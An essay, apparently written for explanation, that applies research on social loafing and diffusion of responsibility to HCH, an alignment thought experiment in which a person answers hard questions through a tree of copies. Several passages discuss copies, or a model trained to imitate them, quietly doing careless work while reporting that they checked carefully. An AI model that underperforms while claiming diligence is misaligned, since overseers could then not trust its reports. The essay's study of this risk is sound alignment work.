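# Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility among many interchangeable contributors

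## Why might a person who is one of millions of copies become careless?

Social loafing is people's tendency to work less hard when their output is pooled with that of others than when they do the same work individually. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people feel less obliged to act, or less to blame, because others could act or share the blame. Social psychologists have studied both effects for decades, in experiments where volunteers pulled ropes, clapped, solved mazes or overheard what they thought was an emergency.

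Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility are both relevant to a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In this thought experiment, called HCH, a person answers a hard question with the help of a vast number of copies of themselves. The quality of the answer depends on how well each copy does its small part. People do not always work conscientiously when they are one of many, so a copy might become careless.

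### A person who consults copies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post he first published in 2016. In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". Christiano offered HCH as his best precise statement of "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

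Each copy receives one question and returns one answer, and may ask further copies subquestions. Vaniver, in a comment on paulfchristiano's post, gives the example of a mathematical conjecture. The copy of Hugh at the top cannot prove it but sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for each lemma separately. The copy that receives the first lemma cannot prove it either, and splits it again. Further down, a copy receives a piece small enough to prove directly, and the copies pass the proofs back up.

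The questions and subquestions form a tree with the original question at the top. Suppose that each copy asks ten subquestions and that there are six levels below the top. The number of copies is then

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = (10⁷ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111.

One million of the copies are at the bottom of the tree and answer without asking anyone. The other 111,111 split questions and combine answers, and anything a bottom copy writes must pass through six of them, the last at the top, before it can affect the final answer. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up hard questions, gives each worker 15 minutes. At that rate, the copies in the example tree together do about 278,000 hours of work, or some 139 years of full-time employment.

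People who discuss HCH often imagine larger trees. Another commenter asked what a tree of about 1.1 billion copies could do, with ten queries per person, ten levels in all and a day of thinking each. paulfchristiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could pass data along without reading it, and added that most people were less optimistic.

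### What a trained system would imitate

Nobody can build HCH itself, since nobody can copy a person, let alone without limit. Engineers could instead train a system to approximate it, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one way to do so. A person breaks a question into subquestions, gives those to copies of an AI model, and uses the results to write an answer. The model then learns to predict the answers that the person and the copies produce together. At first the model's output is random, so the person is in effect working alone. Once the model has learned to answer easy questions, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, the model learns those in turn, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the finished model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would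 do. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) notes that a version that learns purely by imitation would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

Each copy's care matters because the model learns to imitate what the person does, which may differ from what the person ought to do. If the person skims a long question, skips a check or writes a confident answer after a half-hearted look, the model learns those habits too. Hubinger says more generally that the safety of HCH depends heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow, and that they might follow a bad policy by accident. Carelessness that comes from feeling unimportant would be an accident of this kind. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues do not show whether it would arise, because they replaced the person with a hand-written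 algorithm, which cannot become discouraged. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

One worker's carelessness can affect the rest of the work. Ought points out that a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and that a wrong answer from the middle can spread upwards if the workers who receive it are not careful. The chance that at least one call to the worker fails also rises with the number of calls.

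Unlike a rope-puller, a worker in the tree can also slack by delegating, reducing her responsibility by doing a tiny bit of the work and passing on the rest. Delegating is legitimate and partly the point of the scheme, but she still has to judge how much to take on and tell the copy above how far it can rely on her result. Vaniver observed that, at the extreme, a Hugh who passes every question down unchanged creates an infinite tower in which nobody does any work.

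The definition of HCH doesn't say whether a copy would know that it was a copy, a question Richard Kennaway raised in the same discussion. A Hugh who believes that he is the only person working on a problem has no other contributors to hide among. The worry about loafing applies to a Hugh who understands the arrangement. He can work out that nine in ten copies are at the bottom of the example tree, so when he receives a small question, he is very probably one of the million there.

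How easily a worker becomes careless also depends on how one imagines the job. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, has described two versions that differ on this point. In the first, named after Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, a hired worker called Bob sees a single question, thinks briefly, perhaps asks other workers some subquestions, and returns an answer. The reasons to trust the result are that Bob means well and reasons as a human does, and that somebody could read the messages. In the second, the "Overseer's Manual", a team of safety researchers writes a manual on how to split up questions and tests the method on people like Bob. The team also has Bob study the manual closely and monitors the quality of his work, so trust rests mostly on the team's preparation.

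Saunders considers the hired-worker picture incomplete because it omits the design work that might keep a very large system from going wrong. It also leaves more room for loafing. Bob may mean well, but he cannot see what his answer is for, and quite possibly nobody will look at it. Bob could still loaf if he had a manual and a monitor, since a bored worker can follow a manual badly, but somebody would have decided what a good answer looks like and would compare his work with it.

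### The psychologists' terms

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) coined the term "social loafing" after finding a "sizable decrease" in effort among students who clapped and shouted in groups. They distinguished it from coordination loss, which is the output a group loses when people try just as hard but their efforts fit together badly. For example, rope-pullers lose force when they tug at different moments, and people who shout together lose volume because their sound waves partly cancel. To isolate effort, the researchers put blindfolds and headphones on participants and led them to believe they were shouting with others when each was shouting alone, so bad coordination could not explain any remaining drop.

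A tree of copies could suffer from both poor coordination and reduced effort. If one copy words a subquestion ambiguously, another may carefully answer the wrong question. Poor coordination causes that loss, and more diligence from the copies at the bottom of the tree would not have prevented it.

Experimenters often measure loafing by comparing collective work, where people pool their outputs into one product, with coactive work, where they work beside each other but their outputs stay separate, as when typists in one room each finish their own letter. HCH has features of both. Whoever asked the original question sees a single answer, but a copy that asks ten subquestions gets ten separate answers and can read them one at a time.

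The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on bystanders. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave three reasons why a witness who knows of other witnesses may hold back. The witnesses share the duty to help, they share any blame for not helping, and somebody may already have helped, making further help redundant. A copy could similarly think that checking is everybody's job, that nobody will trace a bad final answer to it, and that some copy higher up will catch the mistake. Latané and colleagues see loafing as similar in structure to bystander inaction, because the experimenter's demand for effort is divided among group members much as responsibility for helping is divided among witnesses.

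Psychologists often report their results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. Suppose people solve 50 problems on average when they work individually, with a standard deviation of 10, and 45 when they pool their results. Then d = (50 − 45) / 10 = 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

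### Effort, feeling and consequence

The worry about careless copies can involve three separate questions: whether each copy makes less effort, whether each feels less responsible, and whether one copy's error actually matters less when there are a million others. Evidence on one question does not settle the others.

In Darley and Latané's work, participants' behaviour differed from what they reported feeling. They sat alone in small rooms and heard over an intercom what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Those who believed that several others were listening were slower to report it. Asked afterwards, they said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. A researcher who relied on their account would have missed the effect. Conversely, a worker may feel fully responsible for a task and still do it badly because he is tired.

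Whether a copy's error matters depends on how the copies further up the tree use its answer. If a copy multiplies ten numbers it got from below, one wrong number makes the product wrong, however little of the total work went into it. But if ten copies answer the same question and the majority decides, one wrong answer among them doesn't change the result. So a copy that feels unimportant could be right or badly mistaken.

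### From laboratory groups to copies

All the evidence on how a copy would behave is by analogy, because no experimenter has copied a person. The available measurements are of people, mostly strangers in small groups, and of AI systems, and applying either to HCH requires an inference. A copy's situation differs in several ways from that of a volunteer in a laboratory group.

- The copy never sees the others. In the first clapping experiment by Latané and colleagues, six students sat in a semicircle in full view of each other. A copy meets its fellows only as a question from above or an answer from below. The intercom study comes closer, since its participants heard only voices and could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

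- The others are identical to the copy. Volunteers usually know little about how able or diligent their partners are. A copy knows exactly what kind of worker the others are, and whatever tempts it to coast probably tempts them as well.

- Copies share their goals. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, treats pooled work as a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by holding back and everyone loses if all do so. Copies want the same outcome, which removes part of the conflict, but the effort still costs the copy that makes it. Karnofsky, in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, has a worker wake up as a temporary copy and learn that its job for the day is to write the first half of a report. It has the same deadline and the same family as the original, and it balks anyway. The scene is fiction, but the reluctance is easy to believe.

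- Copies mostly answer different questions. In clapping and rope-pulling everyone does the same thing and the contributions add up, so one person's shortfall is a small subtraction from a sum. A copy may be the only one at work on its question. There are exceptions: Vaniver expected that copies in separate branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times over.

- The copy's task is to be right. Latané and colleagues distinguish maximizing tasks, where success depends on how much or how fast people produce, from optimizing tasks, where it depends on accuracy. Their shouting task was of the maximizing sort, and a ten per cent drop in loudness does not translate into any particular number of wrong answers.

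- Copies have a past in common. Shepperd admits that the groups in this research are groups only "in a very minimal sense", with no shared history, limited communication and little prospect of meeting again. Copies remember the same life up to the moment of copying. After that they exchange nothing but questions and answers, and they have no future together, so in those two respects a handful of strangers in a laboratory resembles the tree better than an office team does.

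## How much less hard do people work when their output is pooled?

The oldest figures come from workers pulling on a rope. In 1927 the German industrial psychologist Walther Moede reported measurements by Ringelmann, whom he described as his student. One person pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, three people together with 160 and eight with 248. The average force per person was 93% of the individual figure in pairs, 85% in groups of three and 49% in groups of eight.

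Moede only briefly summarized Ringelmann's result, and for decades psychologists cited it without having seen the original. As late as 1979, Latané and colleagues described Ringelmann as a German psychologist who never got his study published. Kravitz and Martin (1986) located the original article, published in 1913, and corrected the story in *Ringelmann rediscovered*. Ringelmann was a French agricultural engineer who gathered his data in the 1880s. He mainly wanted to compare methods of pushing or pulling a load horizontally, and was only secondarily interested in comparing individuals with groups. He blamed the loss on poor coordination, although he knew that motivation could play a part.

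Ivan Steiner, a psychologist who studied group productivity, later gave the coordination explanation a precise form. Any two people on a rope can be out of step with each other, so the opportunities for bad coordination grow with the number of pairs. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two people, 3 for three and 28 for eight. The missing force grows at the same rate. Measured in units of one person's full pull, it is

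- 2 × 0.07 = 0.14 for two people,
- 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 for three people,
- 8 × 0.51 = 4.08 for eight people.

Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives 0.14, 0.15 and 0.15, so the group seems to lose about a seventh of one person's pull for each pair of members.

The close fit does not prove that coordination was the cause. The totals would be the same if each person eased off by 7% of full strength for every companion on the rope. A gauge at the end of the rope could show the same reading whether eight people pulled half-heartedly or pulled as hard as they could at different moments.

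### People who only believed that others were pulling

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, first repeated the measurement with better equipment. They built a wooden frame with six pulling stations and angled footrests to prevent slipping, and used a crank to keep the rope taut so that nobody had to hold up its weight. The volunteers were 102 male students in groups of six. Each pulled alone and in groups of every size up to six, for at most six seconds at a time, and nobody learned any scores until the end.

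People pulled at 91% of their individual strength in pairs, 82% in groups of three and 78% in groups of six. The differences between groups of three, four, five and six were too small to distinguish from chance, so the steady decline Moede had reported did not reappear. The researchers suspected that slipping feet and awkward angles had added to the losses in Ringelmann's experiment, but Moede's account gave too little detail for them to check.

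In their second study, each session had one real volunteer and five helpers who pretended to be volunteers. The real volunteer always stood at the front of the rope and wore a blindfold, supposedly because the study was about visual feedback. When he was meant to be pulling with others, nobody else pulled, but the helper behind him made the rope sway by an inch or two, and he heard occasional sounds of exertion. When it was his turn to rest, he took off the blindfold and watched the helpers pull in earnest. None of the volunteers became suspicious, and they often laughed in surprise when the researchers told them the truth.

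In these sham groups, the men pulled with about 90% of their solo force when they believed that one other person was pulling, 85% in supposed groups of three and 86% in supposed groups of six. They had no one to coordinate with, so bad timing cannot explain the whole loss in real groups. These averages come from 36 students, after the researchers excluded five who had jerked the rope.

Latané and colleagues concluded that reduced effort explained virtually all of the loss in rope-pulling. The claim is fair for groups of three, where real groups lost 18 percentage points and sham groups lost 15. It is too strong for groups of six, where the losses were 22 and 14 points, leaving about a third to coordination. Ingham and colleagues cautioned against strictly comparing the two studies because the procedures differed slightly.

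Latané and colleagues also noticed a weakness in the design. A volunteer who pulled alone had five idle people watching him, while one who believed he was pulling with five others had none. People may try harder at a simple task in front of a larger audience, so the volunteers might have made an extra effort when they pulled alone, rather than slackening when they believed they had company.

### Shouting into headphones

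In the first experiment by Latané and colleagues, eight groups of six male students clapped and cheered in full view of each other. Sound pressure (the physical strength of the sound wave) per person fell to 71% of the individual level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. This experiment could not establish how much less hard the students worked in groups.

Acoustics alone predicts nearly all of those losses. When several independent sources are equally loud, their combined pressure grows only with the square root of their number, because the peaks of one wave often meet the troughs of another. Six equally loud people produce √6, or about 2.45, times the pressure of one, which is 41% as much per person. The same rule gives 71% for pairs and 50% for groups of four. Six students clapping as hard as they could would therefore have produced about what the researchers measured. Latané and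 colleagues recognised that some of the loss could come from sound cancellation and from voices pointing in different directions and peaking at different times.

Their second experiment, the one with blindfolds and headphones, therefore used sham groups. The researchers tested six groups of six men. During every shout the headphones played a loud recording of six people shouting, so that nobody could hear himself or anyone else. Before each trial a recorded voice announced who was to shout. On some trials the researchers switched one man's headphones to a track that told him one other person or the whole group would shout with him, while the other five heard that he would shout alone. The experiment also dealt with the problem of the audience, because only the experimenters could observe the shouting and so the audience stayed the same size throughout.

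Men who believed one other person was shouting with them shouted at 82% of their individual level, and those who believed five others were shouting with them shouted at 74%. In real groups, output per person was 66% of the individual level in pairs and 36% in groups of six.

The table shows how far output per person fell below the individual level, in percentage points. The loss in sham groups can come only from reduced effort. Subtracting it from the loss in real groups gives a rough estimate of the loss caused by poor coordination.

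| Task and group size | Loss in real groups | Loss in sham groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, 2 people (Ingham and colleagues) | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Rope, 3 people | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Rope, 6 people | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Shouting, 2 people (Latané and colleagues) | 34 | 18 | 16 |
| Shouting, 6 people | 64 | 26 | 38 |

The figure in the first row can be negative because the real and sham groups on the rope consisted of different students. For shouting, Latané and colleagues attributed about half the loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination. If the two effects are multiplied instead of subtracted, coordination accounts for more of the loss. Six men who each shout at 74% of their strength, and whose voices combine at 49% efficiency, produce 0.74 × 0.49 = 0.36 of their potential. The drop in effort is 26% on either calculation.

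The men in these two experiments held back between a tenth and a quarter of their strength when they thought they were working in a group. There were only 72 men, all students at two American universities, and they worked in bursts of five or six seconds. Each man performed both individually and in supposed groups, which may have exaggerated the difference. Latané and colleagues suspected that people might save their strength during group trials and use it on the individual ones, for which they could get credit. A copy in HCH who answers one question has no later trial to save strength for, so that part of the loss would not apply.

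Later researchers studied loafing in other tasks. *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, an open textbook chapter by Schimmel and Daniel, mentions studies of student projects, workplaces and sports teams, but no recent direct repetition of either sham-group experiment. The evidence that loafing is a general tendency comes mainly from many varied studies. Two large reviews have averaged their results, with apparently conflicting findings.

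### Two averages

*Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993), a meta-analysis of 163 effect sizes from 78 studies, found that people worked less hard when their output was pooled. The average effect was d = 0.44, which is roughly moderate. If the results of individual and pooled work both follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen person working individually would outperform a randomly chosen person whose work is pooled about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if pooling made no difference.

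The average combines two very different groups of studies. The effect was 0.76 where researchers had predicted loafing and about zero where they had not. A favourable interpretation is that researchers knew which conditions cause loafing and could produce or prevent it. A less favourable one is that researchers sometimes write their predictions after seeing the results, which makes any theory look good. The difference between the groups is not enough to show how much each explanation contributed.

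The overall average depends on what researchers chose to study. Suppose, for simplicity, that every comparison counts equally and that the effect is exactly 0.76 where researchers predicted loafing and zero elsewhere. An average of 0.44 then means that they predicted loafing in about 58% of the comparisons. If they had predicted it in only a quarter, the average would have been 0.19, even though people would have behaved no differently in any of the experiments.

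In *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) assembled a much larger collection, with 622 effect sizes and 320,632 people. They preregistered the analysis, meaning they recorded their plan before carrying it out. On average, they found no effect of teamwork on effort.

Torka and colleagues combined research on loafing with research on effort gains, in which people work harder in a group than individually, so their result does not refute the earlier one. Most earlier researchers had looked for one or the other, according to a press release from the research team's university, TU Dortmund (2021). When a reviewer mixes the two kinds of study, the effects can cancel. If half the comparisons show a loss of 0.4 and half a gain of 0.4, the average is zero, even though working in a team changed people's effort in every comparison. Torka and colleagues found both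 losses and gains, depending on how the team's work was organised.

Teamwork also covers more than the pooled work of the rope and shouting experiments, where nobody could tell how much each person had contributed. In a swimming relay the team wins or loses together, but anyone can look up each swimmer's time. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swims in individual and relay races for *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, which reported effort gains in teams. If Torka and colleagues included those swims, the swims may account for most of the 320,632. The number of effect sizes is therefore a better guide to the breadth of the evidence than the number of people.

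Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results more readily than dull ones, could distort both averages. Suppose the true effect of pooling is small, d = 0.2, and many teams test it by comparing 20 people who work individually with 20 who work collectively. By the usual standard, the measured d must be at least about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals printed only significant results, every published study that found loafing would report an effect more than three times the true one. Some of the 163 comparisons in the 1993 review showed no loafing, so publication cannot have been that selective, but milder selection would still have inflated the average.

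The 2021 average being close to zero does not rule out this bias. Researchers who study loafing have an interest in finding losses, and those who study effort gains have an interest in finding gains, so selective publication could exaggerate both without changing their average. One remedy is to look for unpublished results. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) circulated a notice, *Call for unpublished Data*, apparently for this meta-analysis, asking researchers for such results. It also asked about papers that had not been available online before September 2019, so the review's coverage probably ends around then.

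Neither 0.44 nor zero is a good forecast for a copy, because each is an average over whatever situations researchers happened to set up, and a copy would be in one particular situation. The averages do show that people don't always slacken when they join a group, and that the slackening Latané and colleagues measured was not limited to shouting.

### Laboratories, workplaces and difficult tasks

Karau and Williams found an average effect of 0.47 in laboratory studies and 0.25 in field studies, which observe people in ordinary settings such as workplaces and schools. TU Dortmund reported that in the later meta-analysis, too, motivation losses seemed larger in the laboratory than in the field, while motivation gains showed no such difference. It added that psychologists may therefore have overestimated how much losses matter in practice.

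*In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, by Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, reviews field studies and studies in which people respond to a description of a situation, and concludes that people often work harder in groups than individually. They argue that social psychologists came to see losses of effort in groups as almost inevitable because their theories were pessimistic and they relied mostly on laboratory experiments.

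Ingham and colleagues wondered whether established teams, such as rowing crews, would hold back less than students who had just met. Torka and colleagues later found that the effect of teamwork on effort did not detectably depend on whether a team had formed just for the study, or on how meaningful the task was. These findings don't support explaining the gap by the fact that laboratory groups consist of strangers doing something pointless. It would therefore be rash to assume that copies would be immune to loafing because they remember the same life or care about the question.

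Part of the gap between the laboratory effect (d = 0.47) and the field effect (d = 0.25) may come from how researchers calculate d, which divides the average drop in output by the standard deviation. Factory output depends on machines, materials and the time of year as well as on effort, and this extra variation raises the standard deviation. If it doubled the standard deviation, field workers could in principle slacken as much as students in a laboratory and still show about half the effect.

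Studies outside the laboratory also leave room for other causes. Latané and colleagues contrasted Soviet collective farms, where peasants moved from field to field with little stake in the results, with Israeli kibbutzim, communal farms that kept 16% of the country's chickens in 1959 and produced 22% of its eggs. The comparison suggests that people can work collectively without slacking. But the two kinds of farm differed in many ways besides how they shared out labour, and good hens and feed could also have contributed to the kibbutzim's high egg production.

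Task difficulty matters even more for HCH, because the copies' work is thinking. On complex tasks, Karau and Williams found an average effect of about −0.11, meaning people did slightly better when they pooled their work. This average comes from only seven comparisons. If each had compared two groups of 20 people, the margin of error would be roughly 0.23 in either direction, so the true effect could be a modest gain, a small loss or nothing.

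Performance is also a poor measure of effort when a task is difficult. Someone who pulls less hard on a rope exerts less force, but someone who worries less about a puzzle may solve it sooner, and someone who tries very hard may still fail. People may therefore put less effort into complex tasks when their output is pooled, even if the measured effect on performance is near zero.

It is also unclear which tasks in HCH count as complex. The original question may be extremely hard, but the point of the tree is to break it into pieces that a copy can handle easily. If people loaf mainly on simple work, the copies at the bottom, who are the great majority, have the kind of work on which loafing is likely. This is an inference from the shape of the tree, however, and even a small question, such as one about a step in a proof, takes more thought than shouting does.

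### What people report about their own effort

When Karau and Williams looked at studies that asked participants how hard they tried, the average effect was only d = 0.11, compared with 0.44 overall. People's own accounts left out most of the loafing, so asking a copy whether it was slackening may not reveal much.

Torka and colleagues found the same pattern, and also that people's reports reflected their effort when they had objectively worked harder in a team, but not when they had worked less hard. So a claim to have made an extra effort is some evidence that the person did, but a claim to have worked as hard as usual is weak evidence against loafing.

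There is at least one exception, involving mental work. Latané and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment by Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latané in which people evaluated poems and editorials. Those in a group of unidentifiable evaluators said they had put in less thought than those who were solely responsible. So people do sometimes notice or admit that they eased off, perhaps more readily when they haven't been asked for maximum physical effort.

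People might under-report loafing because they don't notice it, since a person pulling at 85% of full strength is still pulling hard and has nothing to compare the feeling with. Or they may notice it and prefer not to tell the researcher who asked them to do their best. Ingham and colleagues suggested something similar, that students pulling a rope may have put on a convincing show of strain while using less than their full strength. A gap between reported and measured effort fits both explanations.

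If people do not notice that they are working less hard, a copy could sincerely believe it was as careful as ever and still skip a check it would have made when working individually. If people notice but conceal it, a copy would feel the change and could in principle admit it, perhaps more frankly to another copy of itself than a student would to an experimenter. In either case, the copy above could learn little about whether the work had been worse than usual from a note at the end of an answer saying "I checked this carefully".

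The same problem affects predictions. A reader who imagines being one of a million copies and concludes that she would work just as hard is reporting on a situation she has never been in. Studies that ask people how they would act in an imagined group share this weakness, and if people overlook their losses in imagination as they do in memory, such studies will tend to find too many gains. A better test would tell the same person that she is the sole worker for one set of questions and one of many for a comparable set, then count the errors in each set.

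## What makes people slacken in a group?

In their 1993 meta-analysis of loafing studies, Karau and Williams proposed an explanation called the Collective Effort Model. It builds on the older idea that people work hard when they believe the work will bring them something they want. A person who joins a group may want the same things as before but come to see hard work as a poor way to get them.

### A chain of beliefs

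Shepperd and Taylor, in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*, illustrate the idea with a student writing a term paper. Her motivation has three components. Expectancy is her belief that trying harder will produce a better paper. Instrumentality is her belief that a better paper will get a better grade. Value is how much she wants the grade, minus the burden of the work. The three multiply, so a student who badly wants a good grade and is sure she can write a good paper will still not try if she thinks the teacher grades at random.

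Suppose the student writes one section of a group report instead. Expectancy and value work as before, but instrumentality now has three links. Her section must improve the report, a better report must earn the group a better grade, and that grade must bring her something she wants.

To illustrate the effect of the extra links with invented numbers, suppose each belief has a strength between 0 and 1 and the grade is worth 10 to her.

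- If she writes a paper individually, her motivation is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2.
- If she writes a section of a group report and every link is strong, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.8.
- If she thinks her section will hardly affect the report, it is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.3.

The extra links reduce her motivation a little even when they are strong, and one weak link nearly eliminates it. The grade would have to be worth about 222 to her to bring her motivation back to 7.2 with the weak link in place.

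The link between a member's work and the group's result can be understood as the difference between two chances. If a report has a 90% chance of being good when her section is good and an 85% chance when it is poor, the link is 0.05. It is also 0.05 if the chances are 7% and 2%. Shepperd similarly argues that people see no connection between their work and the result when the goal is out of reach or when the group will reach it without them, so they have the same reason to slacken in both cases.

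People can want several things at once. The student may enjoy the subject, feel she owes the others her effort, or hope that somebody will notice how hard she worked, and each of these wants has its own chain. Shepperd and Taylor think this kind of theory can account for virtually every study of loafing, but that is weak support for it, because a researcher who finds unexpected effort can always suppose that the participants wanted something nobody had thought of. Experiments that deliberately weaken one link are better evidence.

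Shepperd and Taylor ran two of these experiments. Students in small groups wrote down as many uses for a knife as they could, one per slip of paper. In half the conditions, the experimenter counted each student's slips. In the other half, the students put their slips in a shared box, and she said she could not tell who had written what. In fact she could, because each student's slips were a slightly different size or colour.

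In the first experiment, the top tenth of groups would win pizza or cinema tickets, and the researchers varied whether students thought their group could win. They gave false feedback after each of four practice rounds, telling some students that their group was staying around the 90th percentile and others that it had fallen from the 86th to the 49th. The second experiment varied the prize rule. Either seven in ten groups would win pizza, or a good performance would only earn entry into a lottery with long odds. Control groups in both experiments heard nothing about a prize. The table gives the average number of uses per student.

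| | Good chance of a prize | Poor chance | No prize mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, slips anonymous | 28.4 | 21.1 | 20.0 |
| First experiment, slips counted | 28.4 | 37.9 | 28.4 |
| Second experiment, slips anonymous | 23.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Second experiment, slips counted | 24.4 | 24.2 | 20.9 |

Anonymous students worked hard when they had a good chance of a prize, but an unlikely prize had almost no effect, as the multiplication implies. Students whose slips the experimenter counted worked hard regardless of their chances of winning.

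The first experiment is weaker evidence than its averages suggest. It had about 17 students per condition, and the key differences were significant only because the researchers tested for a change in the direction they had predicted. It also weakened a slightly different link from the one intended. Students told that their group was doing badly lost confidence in the group, but they rated their own effort as just as necessary to a good result as the other students did. They seem to have given up because the goal looked out of reach, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who think they are not needed.

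In the second experiment, students with the poor odds overestimated their chance of winning. They heard that it was currently 1 in 200, rising to 1 in 20 if their group did well. Asked how likely they were to win if they worked hard, they said 24% on average. In pilot sessions, students whose real chance was below 2% had put it at around 60%. Motivation depends on the links as people perceive them, so someone whose effort has a tiny chance of mattering may think the chance is larger. But the prospect of winning pizza encourages wishful thinking, and a copy in HCH might judge its own importance more objectively.

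### Whether anyone can judge the work

Counting each student's slips gives her a reason to work whatever the other students do, because her effort affects how many slips she produces, and that number makes a good or bad impression. Shepperd and Taylor argue that evaluation turned the collective task into an individual one.

Another shouting experiment established that being identifiable matters. As Shepperd describes it, Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) first repeated the procedure with blindfolds and headsets, and students again shouted less when they believed others were shouting with them. The researchers then gave each student a microphone and explained that they could now tell how loudly each person shouted on every trial. The students then shouted equally loudly whether they thought they were alone, in a pair or in a group of six.

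People may still slacken when their work is identifiable if they think it can't be compared with anyone else's. Harkins and Jackson (1985) asked people to think of uses for an object, and varied whether the researchers could tell whose ideas were whose and whether participants believed that everyone had the same object. Identifiable people produced more uses than anonymous people only if they thought the others had the same object. Those who thought the objects differed apparently reasoned that nobody could tell whether twelve uses for one object was better or worse than twenty for another.

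People may also work harder when they can judge their own performance, evidently because they care how they look to themselves. Szymanski and Harkins (1987) had participants list uses for an object and told some anonymous participants that they would later learn the average number students had listed the previous term. These participants listed more uses than anonymous participants who expected no such comparison, even though the experimenter still could not tell who had listed what.

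In Karau and Williams's meta-analysis, people loafed much less in studies where others could evaluate their contributions to pooled work. The average loafing effect was d = 0.59 where others could evaluate only individual work, and 0.08 where they could also evaluate what each person contributed to pooled work. The studies differed in other ways too, but a drop that large makes it likely that much of what psychologists call loafing is a response to working unobserved. Torka and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that evaluation potential affects how teamwork changes effort. They found that social comparison potential, or whether team members can measure themselves against one another, also has an effect.

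Nearly all these experiments measured how much people produced. Shepperd notes that expecting to be evaluated can lead people to make more contributions but worse ones, particularly on tasks that call for originality. A copy told that somebody would judge its answer might write a longer or safer answer without checking it more carefully.

### Whether the group needs the work

Being unseen is only one reason people slacken in a group, so measuring each member's effort would not fully solve the problem. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, tested another cause, the belief that the group's result will be much the same whether or not one tries. Students performed a task that involved blowing air, and the researchers led them to believe that they were better or worse at it than the others in their group. The group's score was either the total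 of its members' scores, the best member's score or the worst member's score.

Students who believed they were strong tried harder when their group's best score counted than when its worst did, and students who believed they were weak did the opposite. Both kinds of student eased off when the rule made it likely that someone else's score would count.

In the second experiment, with 73 students, effort fell as groups grew, both when the best score counted and when the worst did. Everyone knew that the researchers could identify each member's output at every group size, so the students could not slacken unnoticed. Dispensability could explain the decline. If eight people are equally good and only the best score counts, each has a one-in-eight chance of setting it, compared with one in two in a pair. The first experiment, with 189 students, had found no effect of group size, which Kerr and Bruun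 blamed on a flaw in the procedure that they then removed. That kind of explanation deserves some suspicion, but a third experiment broadly agreed with the other two, and Torka and colleagues confirmed the importance of dispensability in their much larger collection of studies.

People may also feel dispensable because others are supplying the same thing. Harkins and Petty (1982) had students watch a television screen divided into four quadrants and report signals. Some believed that three other people were watching the same quadrant, and others believed that each person had a different one. Within each group, some thought their reports were identifiable and others thought they were anonymous. Students made many errors only when they thought that their reports were anonymous and that others were watching the same quadrant.

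This is perhaps the classic loafing experiment closest to the work in HCH, because it measured mistakes. A copy checking a proof for gaps is more like someone watching a screen for signals than someone pulling a rope.

Karau and Williams found the same pattern across studies. The average loafing effect was d = 0.03 when people's contributions were unique, and 0.49 and 0.44 in the two sets of comparisons where contributions overlapped. If these averages are taken at face value, people hardly loaf when nobody else is doing the same job.

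Difficulty may work in a similar way. In another experiment by Harkins and Petty, people listed uses either for a knife, which has many, or for a detached doorknob, which has few. They worked individually or as anonymous members of a group of nine. Anonymous members listed fewer uses for the knife than individuals did, but not for the doorknob. Harkins and Petty proposed that people with a hard task expect others to miss what they themselves might find. Another possibility is that a doorknob has so few uses that even a diligent person soon runs out, leaving little room for a difference to appear. Shepperd thinks Harkins and Petty argued convincingly against that reading.

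More generally, Shepperd points out that none of these experiments separated the belief that one's work is unnecessary from the belief that it does the group no good. People with redundant work may ease off because they think the group will succeed anyway, or because they see no benefit in what they are doing. They slacken in both cases, but what a manager should say to a discouraged worker might depend on which belief the worker holds.

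### What people expect of the others

How dispensable a person's effort is depends partly on how hard their partners are working, and people respond to their partners' effort in ways that at first seem contradictory. Kerr (1983), in *Motivation losses in task-performing groups*, predicted that people would work less if a capable partner was leaving the work to them. This is called the sucker effect because people do it to avoid being taken for a sucker.

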